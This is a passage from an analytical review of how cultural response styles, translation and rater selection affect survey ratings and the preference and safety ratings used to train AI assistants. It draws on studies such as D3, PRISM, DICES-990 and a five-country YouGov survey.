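| All 55 groups | 3.63 | 4.08 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

Lebanese Muslims chose more than twice as many end points of the rating scale as mainland Japanese respondents. The two Peruvian samples differed even more on the statements, though each had fewer than 80 people.

Differences between groups accounted for 25% to 28% of the variation in each response style. Villar found mostly smaller shares in five rounds of the International Social Survey Programme, each covering 29 to 42 countries. Country accounted for 12% to 29% of the variation in extreme responding, 8% to 20% for acquiescence and 8% to 12% for midpoint responding. The rest was variation among people in the same country, including some noise.

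Suppose a quarter of the variation in extreme responding lies between groups and all scores are normally distributed. If one group is a standard deviation above the average group and another is a standard deviation below it, a random member of the first will give more extreme answers than a random member of the second about 79% of the time. For more typical pairs of groups, the probability is closer to 50%. Culture is therefore a weak guide to how one person uses a scale. But it can still matter to a developer who averages thousands of ratings per country, because individual differences mostly cancel out while a shared habit remains.

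Some apparent differences between countries may come from who took part in the surveys. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that less educated and poorer respondents usually show more acquiescence and extreme responding, although some studies find no link. In *Personality, culture and extreme response style*, personality traits predicted extreme responding better than national culture scores did, and all the effects were small. If a company hires graduates in one country and a broader mix of people in another, their ratings could differ for reasons that have little to do with culture.

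### Whether the pattern depends on the format

Smith and colleagues found that groups that chose many end points for the statements also did so for the portraits. The correlation in extreme responding between the two formats was 0.83 for groups and 0.53 for individuals.

Acquiescence in rating the statements had little or no relation to acquiescence in rating the portraits. The correlation was 0.11 for groups and almost exactly zero for individuals. The Baganda of Uganda were among the groups most inclined to agree with the statements but among the least inclined to see themselves in the portraits. Thai respondents agreed with the statements a little less than average but had the third-highest score on the portraits.

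The cultural values associated with acquiescence also differed between the formats. People agreed with statements more in cultures that stress harmony, similarity to others and openness to influence, which fits the common view that collectivist cultures encourage agreement. They rated the portraits as more like themselves in cultures that stress self-reliance and consistency. An earlier study by Smith had found correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 between countries' acquiescence in different surveys, but those surveys all used agreement scales or similar ones. The two formats in the 2016 study covered different topics, so the format may not be the whole explanation. Smith and colleagues argue that if the topics were responsible, they would also have disrupted the pattern in extreme responding, which they didn't.

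Minor changes to a scale help only a little. In a follow-up study, Harzing and 26 collaborators found that moving from five points to seven reduced people's use of the middle and the ends, but differences between countries remained. The change barely affected differences in agreement. Having people rank the options, a remedy discussed below, removed both kinds of difference.

### Comparing oneself with the neighbors

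People who rate their own patience may judge it against the patience of those around them. Heine and colleagues called the resulting distortion the *reference-group effect* in 2002. Someone of ordinary patience might report being impatient in a very patient society but patient in a less patient one.

In terms of the factor model, suppose people subtract some fraction $c$ of their group's average $\bar u_g$ before they answer:

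$$x_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,(u - c\,\bar u_g) + \varepsilon_i$$

The average answer in the group is then $\alpha_i + \lambda_i(1-c)\bar u_g$. If $c$ is one half, the survey shows half the real difference between two groups. If $c$ is 1, it shows no difference between them, although the answers still rank people correctly within each group. A test of invariance would not detect this, because the shift is proportional to each item's loading, as in the earlier example of courtesy. The reference-group effect can hide real differences in what groups want, in addition to the false differences that response styles can create.

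When Smith and colleagues asked participants how well statements described them, they tried to reduce the effect by telling participants to consider the statements in relation to each other and not to compare themselves with other people. The portrait format serves a similar purpose by giving everyone the same people to compare themselves with.

### Labels that change strength in translation

The labels on a rating scale can differ between countries. The survey program that Villar studied used "strongly agree", "agree", a neutral option, "disagree" and "strongly disagree", but some national teams used weaker wording for "agree" and "disagree". In Denmark, "agree" became *delvis enig*, or "partly agree". Germany used *stimme eher zu*, roughly "tend to agree", in 1999 and 2000, then *stimme zu* ("agree") from 2002 to 2004. A respondent who simply agrees may find "partly agree" too weak and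 choose "strongly agree" instead.

The data fit this explanation. Respondents in countries with softened labels chose end points more often in all five rounds. In Villar's model for 2002, the average share of end-point answers was 49% with softened labels and 25% without. The labels accounted for 28% to 67% of the variation between countries in extreme responding. National scores for individualism, power distance and other cultural dimensions rarely had a significant effect.

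Nobody assigned the labels at random, and only six to eight countries used softened ones in any one round, so something else about those countries could have contributed. Even so, a researcher who ignored the labels could have mistaken the effect of a translator's decision for a trait of the Danes. Translation is unlikely to explain everything, however, because both Peruvian groups in the study by Smith and colleagues answered in Spanish.

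Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that answering in a second language, rather than a native one, makes people agree with statements less often, give fewer extreme answers and choose the midpoint more often. In the 26-country survey, people with better English also gave more extreme answers and fewer middle ones. Harzing and colleagues later found that countries differed less when respondents answered in English, although the reduction was very small on a seven-point scale. A company that has all its raters work in English might therefore see less disagreement between countries than there is.

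### How often scales pass the tests

Rating scales often fail tests of invariance. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* examined 929 comparisons between groups in 96 articles. The original authors had tested only 4% of these comparisons for invariance, and none of those tests could be reproduced. The paper also reports 174 new tests, run where the data allowed. Only 26% reached scalar invariance, which analysts need to compare averages, and 58% failed completely. The comparisons came from psychology in general, not just from studies of different countries.

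*The advancement of measurement invariance testing*, a review of marketing research, found that most cross-cultural studies reached only partial invariance, meaning that some items were not comparable.

*Life satisfaction around the world*, a study of 65 nations, compared language versions of a well-known satisfaction scale within six countries. The same questions reflected life satisfaction in every language. The loadings also matched in China, Iceland, India and the United Arab Emirates, but not in Canada or the Philippines. Scalar invariance failed in all six countries, though narrowly in Canada, China and India. An analyst therefore could not safely compare the average satisfaction of people who answered in different languages, even within one country. Speakers of those languages may also differ in culture, so the wording may not be the cause.

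### Whether a failed test rules out comparison

Researchers disagree about what to do after a scale fails an invariance test. *Clusters of cultures* attributes to Davidov and others the strict view that analysts may compare averages only after establishing scalar invariance. Much of the best-known work on national values would not meet this standard. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016), the sociologist Maksim Rudnev recalls that when he tried to test the self-expression index behind the World Values Survey map, the index departed so far from invariance that the models did not converge.

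Rudnev was criticizing Welzel's work with Inglehart. In a reply that Rudnev published (2016), Welzel argued that such tests use the wrong criterion and lead scholars to reject measures that correlate strongly with the things they should correlate with. For example, if countries with high self-expression scores are also more democratic, the scores are probably measuring something real, even if the individual items correlate poorly with one another.

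Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, added the argument about scale ends described earlier. On a five-point scale, the largest possible standard deviation is 2 when answers average 3, but only 0.87 when they average 4.8.

*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) illustrates the argument with ratings from 30 countries of eight statements about whether society is fair. Countries where respondents largely agreed that the system was unfair, such as Serbia and Lebanon, fitted the model badly. The researchers then applied a statistical adjustment to make the items as comparable as possible. This cut the standard deviation of the country averages from 0.70 to 0.14 and moved Greece, Serbia and Türkiye slightly above India. The adjustment appears to have removed real differences, because the unadjusted averages had a correlation of 0.60 with the quality of government and tracked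 both government and social mobility better than the adjusted ones.

A correlation of 0.60 across 30 countries, however, leaves room for a misleading score in one of them, and India may be an example. Indian respondents rated their society as very fair, although India did poorly on all three outside measures. Two of the eight statements were negative, including one that society gets worse every year. Leaving India out hardly changed the correlations between those two statements and the outside measures. Acquiescence would produce this pattern, because people who agree with every statement seem contented only when the statements are positive. The article leaves India's scores for future research, and other explanations are possible.

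Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, dispute both the statistics and the concepts behind Welzel's position. One disagreement is about how a scale's items relate to what it measures. In a *reflective* measure, the latent variable causes the answers, as a fever raises the reading on every thermometer, so the items should move together. In a *formative* measure, the items define the variable, as income and education might define social status, and they needn't be correlated. Welzel and colleagues treat values as formative. Meuleman and colleagues argue that Welzel's group gives too little theoretical justification for this and ignores its disadvantages for checking a measure's validity.

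Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, restated their case in response and urged researchers to stop accepting the test's results without question. Their argument is about what failing the test proves, so it doesn't establish that scores are comparable.

The formative defense is not much help with preference signals, because a developer who treats a thumbs-up as evidence of satisfaction assumes that satisfaction caused the click. The argument about outside correlations is more useful, but response styles are also related to national conditions. According to Smith and colleagues, for example, a 2005 study found more acquiescence in poorer countries. A biased score may therefore correlate with wealth or good government because of its bias.

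### A recent test case

In *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024) argue that people in different countries used the rating scales differently in a study of love. Sorokowski and colleagues had asked people in 45 countries to rate their experience of love on nine-point scales. Average scores rose with economic development up to a point and then fell. Ulitzsch and colleagues reanalyzed the data with a model that let countries differ in how readily people chose extreme answers.

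The curve's standardized coefficient shrank from −0.29 to −0.14, and the 95% interval for the effect now included zero. Ulitzsch and colleagues conclude that differences in scale use may plausibly explain the original finding. Their caution is warranted because the interval still included effects as large as the original estimate.

Sorokowski and Kowal (2024), in *Reply to*, object that their scale had passed invariance tests, that the new model left out important variables, and that the correction might remove real variation. They also reason that if some countries simply favored high numbers, countries' scores for love and for social media use should rise together, but they found no correlation between the two. This is weak evidence about extreme responding, because extreme responding raises an average when most answers are high and lowers it when most are low. They tried to run the correction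 themselves, but their computer crashed after 11 hours. Neither side has established how much of the curve is real.

### Response style as communication

Some researchers question whether a response style is an error. Van Dijk and colleagues (2009) cite Smith's view that acquiescence expresses a national style of communication. A respondent who agrees with a stranger's statement to keep the conversation pleasant is doing what they would do in most conversations. Statistically removing the agreement would then remove part of the culture the survey was meant to study.

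The 2016 results partly support this, since people in cultures that value harmony agreed with statements more. Smith and colleagues warn that standardizing each person's answers can remove real differences along with the bias. But they still recommend measuring response styles and usually controlling for them before comparing averages.

Whether a developer should remove courtesy from the data depends on what the signal is meant to measure. A user who praises a poor answer out of courtesy may well want a courteous assistant, and removing the courtesy would lose that information. But the praise is still bad evidence that the answer was correct.

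### What carries over to judging AI outputs

Surveys mostly ask people about themselves, whereas raters in different countries can judge exactly the same written answer, so a difference in their ratings cannot come from a difference in the text. The closest survey parallel is *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries*, in which people rated the same 30 fictional characters from short descriptions. Their use of extreme and neutral options still differed clearly between countries. People may have viewed some characters differently, but that is unlikely to explain a pattern across all 30. Using these ratings to correct people's self-reported conscientiousness changed the ranking of the countries.

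Extreme responding therefore probably carries over to star ratings and scores out of 100. It may also affect scales on which raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer to another. In a third study, Harzing and colleagues gave Chinese, Australian and German respondents two kinds of ten-point scale. Respondents used the ends more when these stood for opposites, "Australian" and "Chinese", than when they stood for low and high performance. On the scale with opposites, respondents who had learned more about differences between countries gave more extreme answers. A scale with answer A at one end and answer B at the other is similar, so confident raters may mark stronger preferences than hesitant raters who like the same answer just as much. Developers often reduce the marks to a win or a loss, which removes this problem but also removes any real information about the strength of the preference.

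Acquiescence is less likely to carry over to a choice between two answers, because there is no statement to agree with. It could return if raters had to say whether they agree that an answer is harmful. Acquiescence on one format barely predicted acquiescence on another, so a developer can't use a country's survey score to correct thumbs-up clicks. Thumbs ratings also have no midpoint, so someone who would choose the middle of a survey scale may not click at all. It is hard to estimate how often that happens from surveys that ask everyone for an answer.

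The reference-group effect probably also occurs when people rate an assistant's answers, but they are more likely to compare an answer with other answers they have seen than to compare themselves with their neighbors. If assistants write worse Amharic than English, Amharic speakers may be more satisfied than English speakers with an answer of the same quality. The survey studies did not test this.

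These studies also don't show how large country effects are in ratings of AI. Raj found no reliable link between region and scale use in PRISM, while Villar found that country accounted for up to 29% of the variation in extreme responding. These results don't necessarily conflict, because regions are broader than countries and Raj measured how raters' scores related to a reward model's scores, not how often raters chose the ends of the scale.

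## Studies in which raters from several countries judge the same content

Several research teams have shown the same posts, images or chatbot conversations to people in different countries and compared their ratings. Nearly all asked how offensive, hateful or unsafe the content was. Developers use such ratings to decide what an assistant shouldn't produce, but the ratings don't show how people in different countries judge helpfulness.

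### How the design separates items, raters and groups

Suppose an Egyptian gives one comment an offensiveness rating of 3 and a German gives another comment a 1. The gap could come from the comments, the two people or the two countries. Researchers can separate these if many people from each country rate every comment and each person rates many comments. They then fit a *multilevel model*, which estimates all the sources of variation at once:

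$$x_{ij} = \beta_0 + \delta_g + r_i + s_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the rating that person $i$ gives to item $j$, and $\beta_0$ is the overall average. The term $s_j$ is how far item $j$'s ratings lie above or below that average, $r_i$ is the same measure for person $i$'s ratings, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. The shift $\delta_g$ applies to everyone in group $g$. Because the model also estimates how much individuals vary, an analyst is less likely to mistake the harshness of a few raters for a national trait.

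The model can't show whether the shift is a value difference or an expression difference, however.

### Offensiveness ratings in 21 countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues collected the largest of these data sets, now known as D3, for *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023). They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, with at least 450 in each of eight regions. Each person rated 40 English-language social media comments, including five quality checks, on a five-point scale from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive). Half of the 4,554 comments were ambiguous, and most of the others mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion. At least three people in every region rated each comment.

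Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13). They were lowest, at 0.80, in both Oceania and the Sinosphere, a group of East and Southeast Asian countries that includes China. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The differences persisted when the researchers controlled for age, gender and social status one at a time.

The response styles found in survey research don't easily explain this pattern. Most ratings were near the bottom of the scale, so people who avoid the ends of the scale should have given higher average ratings than people who favor them. Survey respondents in China tend to avoid the ends, yet Chinese participants gave the lowest ratings of any country, below 0.6 on average. A general tendency to choose higher numbers could still explain some of the high averages elsewhere. The Chinese sample was also unusual in age, with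 more than two thirds of participants between 30 and 50. Leaving China out did not remove the regional differences.

Davani and colleagues also tested whether the regional differences arose because people understood the question differently. They gave half the participants a definition of "extremely offensive" language, which mentioned insults, vulgarity and an intention to hurt. The test statistic for regional differences was somewhat lower with the definition (15.2) than without it (19.0), but the differences remained significant. This suggests that different understandings of the word explain only a small part of the regional differences. However, the definition described only the top of the scale, so people could still disagree about what counted as a 1 or a 2.

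The best evidence for a difference in values comes from a 36-statement questionnaire on six moral concerns, which participants completed after rating the comments. Two of the concerns, *Care* (avoiding harm to others) and *Purity* (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), statistically accounted for part of the regional differences. People who scored one point above their country's average on Care, on a scale from 1 to 5, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The figure for Purity was 0.05.

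A habit of choosing high numbers could produce such a link by itself, but it should also have raised all six moral scores. Only two of them helped explain the regional differences. That makes a real difference in values more likely, at least between individuals.

The evidence about national values is weaker. A country's average Care score had a larger estimated effect (0.27) than an individual's deviation from that average, but with only 21 countries the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. In the Sinosphere, people with higher Care scores gave slightly lower offensiveness ratings, a pattern that Davani and colleagues attribute to the data from China. Either the Chinese sample was unusual or one of the two scales worked differently in China.

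### What cultural zone adds to demographics

D3 is one of the eight data sets that Saakyan and colleagues found in their search. They reanalyzed all eight with multilevel models to test whether culture matters after accounting for age, gender and ethnicity. For each data set, they started with a model that contained only raters, items and details such as the topic, then added the demographic variables, and then the rater's cultural zone. They used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether each addition improved the fit by more than chance would.

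Adding cultural zone to demographics improved the fit in six of the eight data sets. The table's last column gives the reduction in *rater variance*, which measures how much raters differ in average harshness.

| Data set | What people rated | Raters | Ratings per item | Reduction in rater variance from adding zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Safety of AI-generated images | 636 | 32 | None |
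| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | 3 | 18.5% |
| PRISM | Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,303 | 1 | 1.1% |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 119 | 52 | 6.5% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 18 | 2.1%, not significant |
| D3 | Offensive comments | 4,309 | 30 | 4.8% |
| CREHate | Hateful posts | 1,039 | 26 | 1.1% |
| Severity | Seriousness of harmful topics | 1,416 | 742 | 3.2% |

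The average reduction was 4.6%, or 2.7% without CulturalFrames. In CulturalFrames, people from each culture rated a different set of images, so a difference between zones may partly reflect the images. PRISM has a similar weakness because each participant rated their own conversation. D3, DICES-990, CREHate and Severity provide cleaner tests because people from different countries rated the same items.

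The two exceptions have different explanations. In NLPositionality, 97% of raters came from a single zone, so there was little data for comparing zones. In DIVE, zone improved the fit on its own but not when added to a model that already included demographics. Nearly all DIVE raters lived in Britain or the United States, and ethnicity may have captured much of what distinguished those born elsewhere.

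DICES-990, which Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, shows how hard it can be to isolate culture. It compares only two countries, the United States and India, so any difference in how the researchers recruited raters in each would look like a difference in culture. In Saakyan and colleagues' reanalysis, Indian raters' odds of judging a conversation unsafe were nearly three times those of American raters, and six times after the model included demographics. But every Indian rater belonged to the same ethnic category, so the model could separate country from ethnicity only by using the Asian raters in the American sample. Age also made a large difference, with the oldest group having about three and a half times the odds of millennials.

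CREHate, published by Lee and colleagues in 2024, covers Australia, Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Africa. Cultural zone alone did not improve the statistical model's fit, but it did once the researchers had added demographics. One reason may be that Singapore and South Africa belong to the same zone, yet only one of them was clearly harsher than the English-speaking countries, so averaging the two hid much of the difference.

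### Items that only one group judged unsafe

A developer may care less about raters' average harshness than about the items a rater pool gets wrong. To count these items, Saakyan and colleagues divided the Inglehart-Welzel map into four quadrants by whether a country's values are traditional or secular and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression. They then looked for items that a majority in exactly one quadrant would judge unsafe. A developer who recruited no raters from that quadrant would classify those items as safe.

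Some quadrants had only a few raters per item, so the researchers worked with probabilities instead of raw majorities. Suppose $k$ of the $n$ raters in a quadrant judged an item unsafe. Starting from the assumption that every rate of unsafe judgments is equally likely, they calculated $H_q$, the probability that the true rate in quadrant $q$ is above one half. The score for an item that only quadrant $q$ finds unsafe is then

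$$S_q = H_q \prod_{q' \neq q} (1 - H_{q'})$$

An item qualified as culturally sensitive if this score was above 0.5 for one quadrant. A quadrant counted only if at least three of its members had rated the item and, where the data allowed, those raters were not all of the same gender, age group or ethnicity.

About 10% of items met this standard. The rate was 13.9% in DIVE, 13.1% in DICES-990, 11.1% in CREHate and 10.9% in D3, but only 3.0% in Severity. The average fell to about 3% with a stricter threshold of 0.7, and to 0.4% with 0.9.

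Chance alone can produce many of these items. Suppose two quadrants have five raters each, and every rater has a 50% chance of judging an item unsafe. The method would label that item culturally sensitive about 30% of the time, even though the quadrants don't differ. With ten raters per quadrant, the rate is still 28%, because a few votes can still determine whether a quadrant's share of unsafe ratings is above or below one half. False alarms are less common for items on which raters mostly agree. If every rater has a 20% chance of judging the item unsafe, the false alarm rate is about 9% with five raters per quadrant and 1% with ten. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces the rate for an evenly divided item with ten raters per quadrant from 28% to 10%. The score is too high partly because its calculation treats the quadrants' opinions as unrelated, when a post that most people in one quadrant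 find vile will usually disgust people elsewhere too.

The count also depends on how people use the scale. Where ratings were graded, Saakyan and colleagues usually treated anything above "completely safe" as unsafe, because they considered a missed danger worse than a false alarm. With this cutoff, two groups that are equally untroubled by a mild post could still give it different labels. If 60% of the first group choose 0 and 40% choose 1, while the second group is more reluctant to use the end of the scale and 40% choose 0 and 60% choose 1, their averages differ by only 0.2 points, but the post counts as safe in the first group and unsafe in the second. In Severity, this cutoff would have made every item unsafe, so the researchers raised it to 3 on a scale from 0 to 4.

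Scale use of this kind can't be the whole explanation, because DICES-990 and CREHate produced similar rates when raters chose between safe and unsafe. But raters still need a personal threshold to make that choice, and those thresholds may differ between cultures.

Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace the missing raters. They trained two small models on human ratings and prompted two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to predict each quadrant's judgment. On DICES-990 and CREHate, the models did better than a rule that labeled everything unsafe, but they did not do so consistently on D3, the only one of the three datasets with all four quadrants. Larger models might do better. In a separate test, the trained models had to distinguish the culturally sensitive items in D3 from items that every quadrant considered safe. One did slightly but significantly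 better than the simple rule, so it might help a developer decide which items to send to more raters. But it may only have learned to recognize borderline posts, which the method often labels sensitive by chance.

### Harsher ratings or different values

In the four larger data sets with enough raters from several quadrants, most of the culturally sensitive items came from the quadrant that gave the harshest ratings overall.

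| Data set | Harshest quadrant | Items only that quadrant judged unsafe | Items only another quadrant judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Traditional, survival | 85 | 38 |
| DICES-990 | Traditional, survival | 107 | 23 |
| D3 | Traditional, survival | 289 | 196 |
| CREHate | Secular, survival | 92 | 82 |

A uniform shift would produce most of the items in the third column without any disagreement about particular posts. In DICES-990, an Indian rater has nearly three times the odds of calling a conversation unsafe that an otherwise similar American rater has. If the American rater had a 40% chance of calling a conversation unsafe, the Indian rater would have a 66% chance. Many conversations that slightly less than half of Americans call unsafe would therefore be called unsafe by most Indians, whatever the conversations were about.

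These counts would look the same whether Indian raters are less tolerant of unsafe content in general than Americans are, or equally tolerant but more inclined to answer "unsafe", perhaps because they think the researchers want them to be careful.

Disagreements about particular items are more informative. Suppose two groups rate two posts for offensiveness, and consider two possible patterns for the second group.

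| | Post A | Post B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Second group, uniform shift | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Second group, reversed order | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The second group's average is the same in both patterns, so a model with only a uniform shift would estimate the same $\delta_g$ for both. In the first pattern, both groups agree that B is worse, and the second group may just tend to give higher numbers. In the second, the groups disagree about which post is worse. Differences in generosity, thresholds or use of end points can't reverse the order, as long as each group gives higher ratings to posts it finds more offensive and applies the same habits to both posts.

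Extreme responding, the tendency to use the ends of a rating scale, can by itself reverse the gap between two groups' ratings. Suppose one group rates the severity of posts A and B as 1 and 3, and a second group rates them 0 and 4. The second group is more lenient about A and harsher about B, but both groups agree that B is worse. To test whether the groups disagree about the content, an analyst should compare how they rank the items, or check whether the gap changes direction between items of similar severity.

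The last column of the earlier table offers some evidence that quadrants disagree about particular items. If they differed only by a uniform shift in ratings, and there were no noise, only the harshest quadrant could be alone in judging an item unsafe, except where too few of its members had rated the item. Yet a different quadrant was alone in doing so for 339 of the 912 items (37%). In D3, for example, the secular self-expression quadrant was the only one to judge 126 of the comments unsafe, although both traditional quadrants gave higher ratings on average.

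Chance could explain many of these cases, since it produces false alarms in both directions. A uniform shift combined with noise would give roughly the pattern in the table, with the most items in the harshest quadrant and a sizable minority in the others. The published counts therefore can't show how much of the disagreement is about particular items.

An analyst could measure this by adding another term to the model:

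$$x_{ij} = \beta_0 + \delta_g + \gamma_{gj} + r_i + s_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The new term $\gamma_{gj}$ is how much more harshly or leniently group $g$ rates item $j$ than its general shift predicts. If $\gamma_{gj}$ varies more than noise would produce, the groups disagree about particular items. Saakyan and colleagues let the effect of culture depend on age and gender, which improved the fit only in D3, but none of their models let it depend on the item. A simpler check would be to randomly split each quadrant's raters in half and see whether the same items stand out in both halves.

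Individual posts show what such a disagreement might look like. In CREHate, 11 of 15 raters from the secular self-expression quadrant judged that a post congratulating Uganda on fighting homosexuality was hateful. Only one of five raters from the secular survival quadrant agreed, although that quadrant was the harshest overall. In D3, all five raters from the traditional self-expression quadrant objected to a post attacking the Catholic Church, while none of the eight from the secular self-expression quadrant did. Both splits could reflect differences in values, but the researchers chose these examples from thousands of items, and a few lopsided votes would occur by chance in a set that large.

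Even a reliable reversal doesn't prove that raters' values differ. Raters may miss an insult because they don't know the slang or the person it refers to, which is likely when people from many countries rate English posts from American websites. Their ratings may also differ from their private views on some topics. For example, some people may see nothing wrong with a post attacking a church but feel they ought to object to it. Topics that people have no particular reason to treat politely would therefore provide better evidence than religion.

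Another useful check is to have people rate content on scales that point in opposite directions, such as offensiveness and politeness. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), a study of American raters, found that Black participants rated the same online comments as more offensive, and the same emails as more polite, than other racial groups did. A habit of choosing high numbers would raise both ratings, whereas stricter standards for language should have lowered the politeness ratings. The evidence is only suggestive, because different people did the two tasks and the standards for comments and work emails may differ.

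Pei and Jurgens also compared each group's average ratings with existing offensiveness scores for the comments. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. The gap can't be due to one group rating every comment higher by the same amount, because that wouldn't change the correlation. But the averages for Black and Asian raters came from fewer people, so they were noisier, which lowers a correlation even when groups agree.

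### How much culture matters

Culture explains little of the variation in how people rate content. Davani and colleagues found that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in offensiveness ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. In a reanalysis of the same data, cultural zone explained about 1% of the variance.

Knowing someone's background may therefore do little to help predict their ratings. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, covering offensiveness, safety, politeness and two other qualities. Adding each person's age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people whose other ratings were in the training data, but adding an identification number helped much more. For new people, the demographic details gave almost no improvement over the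 text alone. They had helped mainly when a person's combination of characteristics was unique, so that the model could use it to identify them. The study did not test country, which might have been more useful if ratings differed between countries as much as they did in DICES-990.

However, the small shares for country and zone measure only the uniform shift, so they don't limit how much groups may disagree about particular items. Suppose the second group in the earlier example rated A as 2 and B as 1. Its average would be 1.5, the same as the first group's, so group membership would explain none of the variance in a model with only a uniform shift, even though the groups disagree about both posts. Without $\gamma_{gj}$ in the model, this disagreement becomes part of the leftover variation and looks like noise.

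Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that judges an item unsafe could make assistants refuse too much. The risk is greatest if that group gives harsher ratings without holding stricter values, because the extra refusals would then protect nobody. A developer could instead subtract each group's average from its ratings. This would remove the uniform shift between groups, including any part that reflected stricter values, but keep the disagreements about particular items. With enough raters per group, the developer could act on those disagreements and look into their causes without first determining what caused the shift.

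## Who supplies the preference data that models are trained on

How much raters' countries matter for a commercial assistant depends on who judged its answers, and companies have published little about that.

### What developers have disclosed

The available figures mostly describe the first assistants trained with RLHF, around 2022, such as OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals made up half of OpenAI's raters, and that most of Anthropic's were white. They took these figures from another academic article rather than the companies' own papers, so they may be imprecise.

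*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) makes the common criticism that preference data have come disproportionately from Western, English-speaking populations. If half of OpenAI's early raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, that was not true of every company. But a rater in Manila who follows an American company's rulebook may be reporting what the rulebook favors rather than what people in Manila like.

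For the models they sell today, companies generally don't publish how many raters they hired, where the raters lived, what their first languages were, or how many judgments came from each country. Without this information, outsiders can't work out how much weight each group had in the pooled comparisons.

Companies have also selected raters in ways that could hide cultural differences. According to Lodoen and Orchard, OpenAI picked raters who often agreed with one another (76% of the time). Anthropic picked people who wrote well, expecting them to be better judges, and they agreed less often (63%).

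Screening raters for agreement with one another can unintentionally exclude a minority culture. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants share one idea of a good answer, the other 20 share a different one, and the two ideas conflict on half of the test questions. Applicants from the larger group will agree with the other applicants about 90% of the time, and those from the smaller group about 60%. A company that kept everyone above 75% would hire nobody from the smaller group, and its raters would agree on every test question.

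### What public data sets can show about countries

Some researchers have published preference data with details about the raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes PRISM, the data set in which Raj measured scale use. Its 1,500 participants were English-speaking crowd workers who were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38, and 1,396 of them went on to talk to chatbots.

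The researchers asked each participant to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that earlier scores wouldn't influence later ones. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation. The researchers gave participants no guidelines about what makes a good answer.

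PRISM is good evidence about which answers individuals preferred, because each person scored several answers to the same message. It is weaker evidence about countries, because participants rated only their own conversations. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. The sample is also uneven. Agarwal and colleagues point out that over 65% of participants were white and over 40% came from Britain or the United States.

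Participants also rated in advance how important various qualities were to them in an assistant. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89 out of 100, with little disagreement. Participants disagreed much more about the importance of an assistant reflecting their values, which they rated 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for preferring a particular answer. A survey of what a country's people want from AI may therefore be a poor guide to what they would choose in a conversation.

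Another weakness of PRISM is that the answers in each set are often too alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tried four standard methods of steering a model toward each end of the two Inglehart-Welzel axes. All four worked poorly with PRISM's answers, because most of the answers leaned toward secular and self-expression values. A religious rater choosing between two equally secular answers cannot show a preference for a religious one. Raters in two countries could therefore appear to agree because the answers they saw differed too little to reveal a disagreement.

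The answers that models write often leave out traditional and survival values. When Zhang and colleagues had models write four answers to an everyday request in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained an answer with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values. When they asked a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", these shares rose to 60% and 53%.

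For their own survey, the researchers chose answers that differed in known ways. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples that matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region. The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Each prompt had four answers: two from opposite ends of a value dimension, one balanced answer, and one ordinary answer from a Llama model. For a prompt about a bereavement, one of the opposing answers might appeal to the user's faith, while the other might say that healing takes time. Participants each saw 20 prompts in a language of their country and picked the answer they liked best.

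Zhang and colleagues scored each choice as 1 for the secular or self-expression answer, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the traditional or survival one, and averaged each person's scores on each axis. In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell into each of the four quadrants. The 21 language models they tested in English gave answers almost entirely in the secular, self-expression quadrant. Only 41% of participants scored at least as high on both axes as the lowest-scoring models.

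We can learn more about countries from this design than from PRISM. People everywhere judged the same answers, apart from translation, and a rater's tendency to give high scores doesn't affect which answer they choose. Since the answers differed on a known dimension, a consistent preference for one end of that dimension is reasonable evidence about values.

The spread within countries is harder to interpret, because people who chose at random would also produce a spread. Each participant saw about seven prompts per axis, if the prompts were evenly divided. Someone who picked randomly among the three curated answers would score 0.5 on average, and about two thirds of such people would score between 0.35 and 0.65. They would cluster around "balanced" and scatter across all four quadrants, much like the real participants. Some of the real spread must be noise from random choices. An analyst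 could measure this noise by splitting each person's prompts in half and checking how closely the two scores agree.

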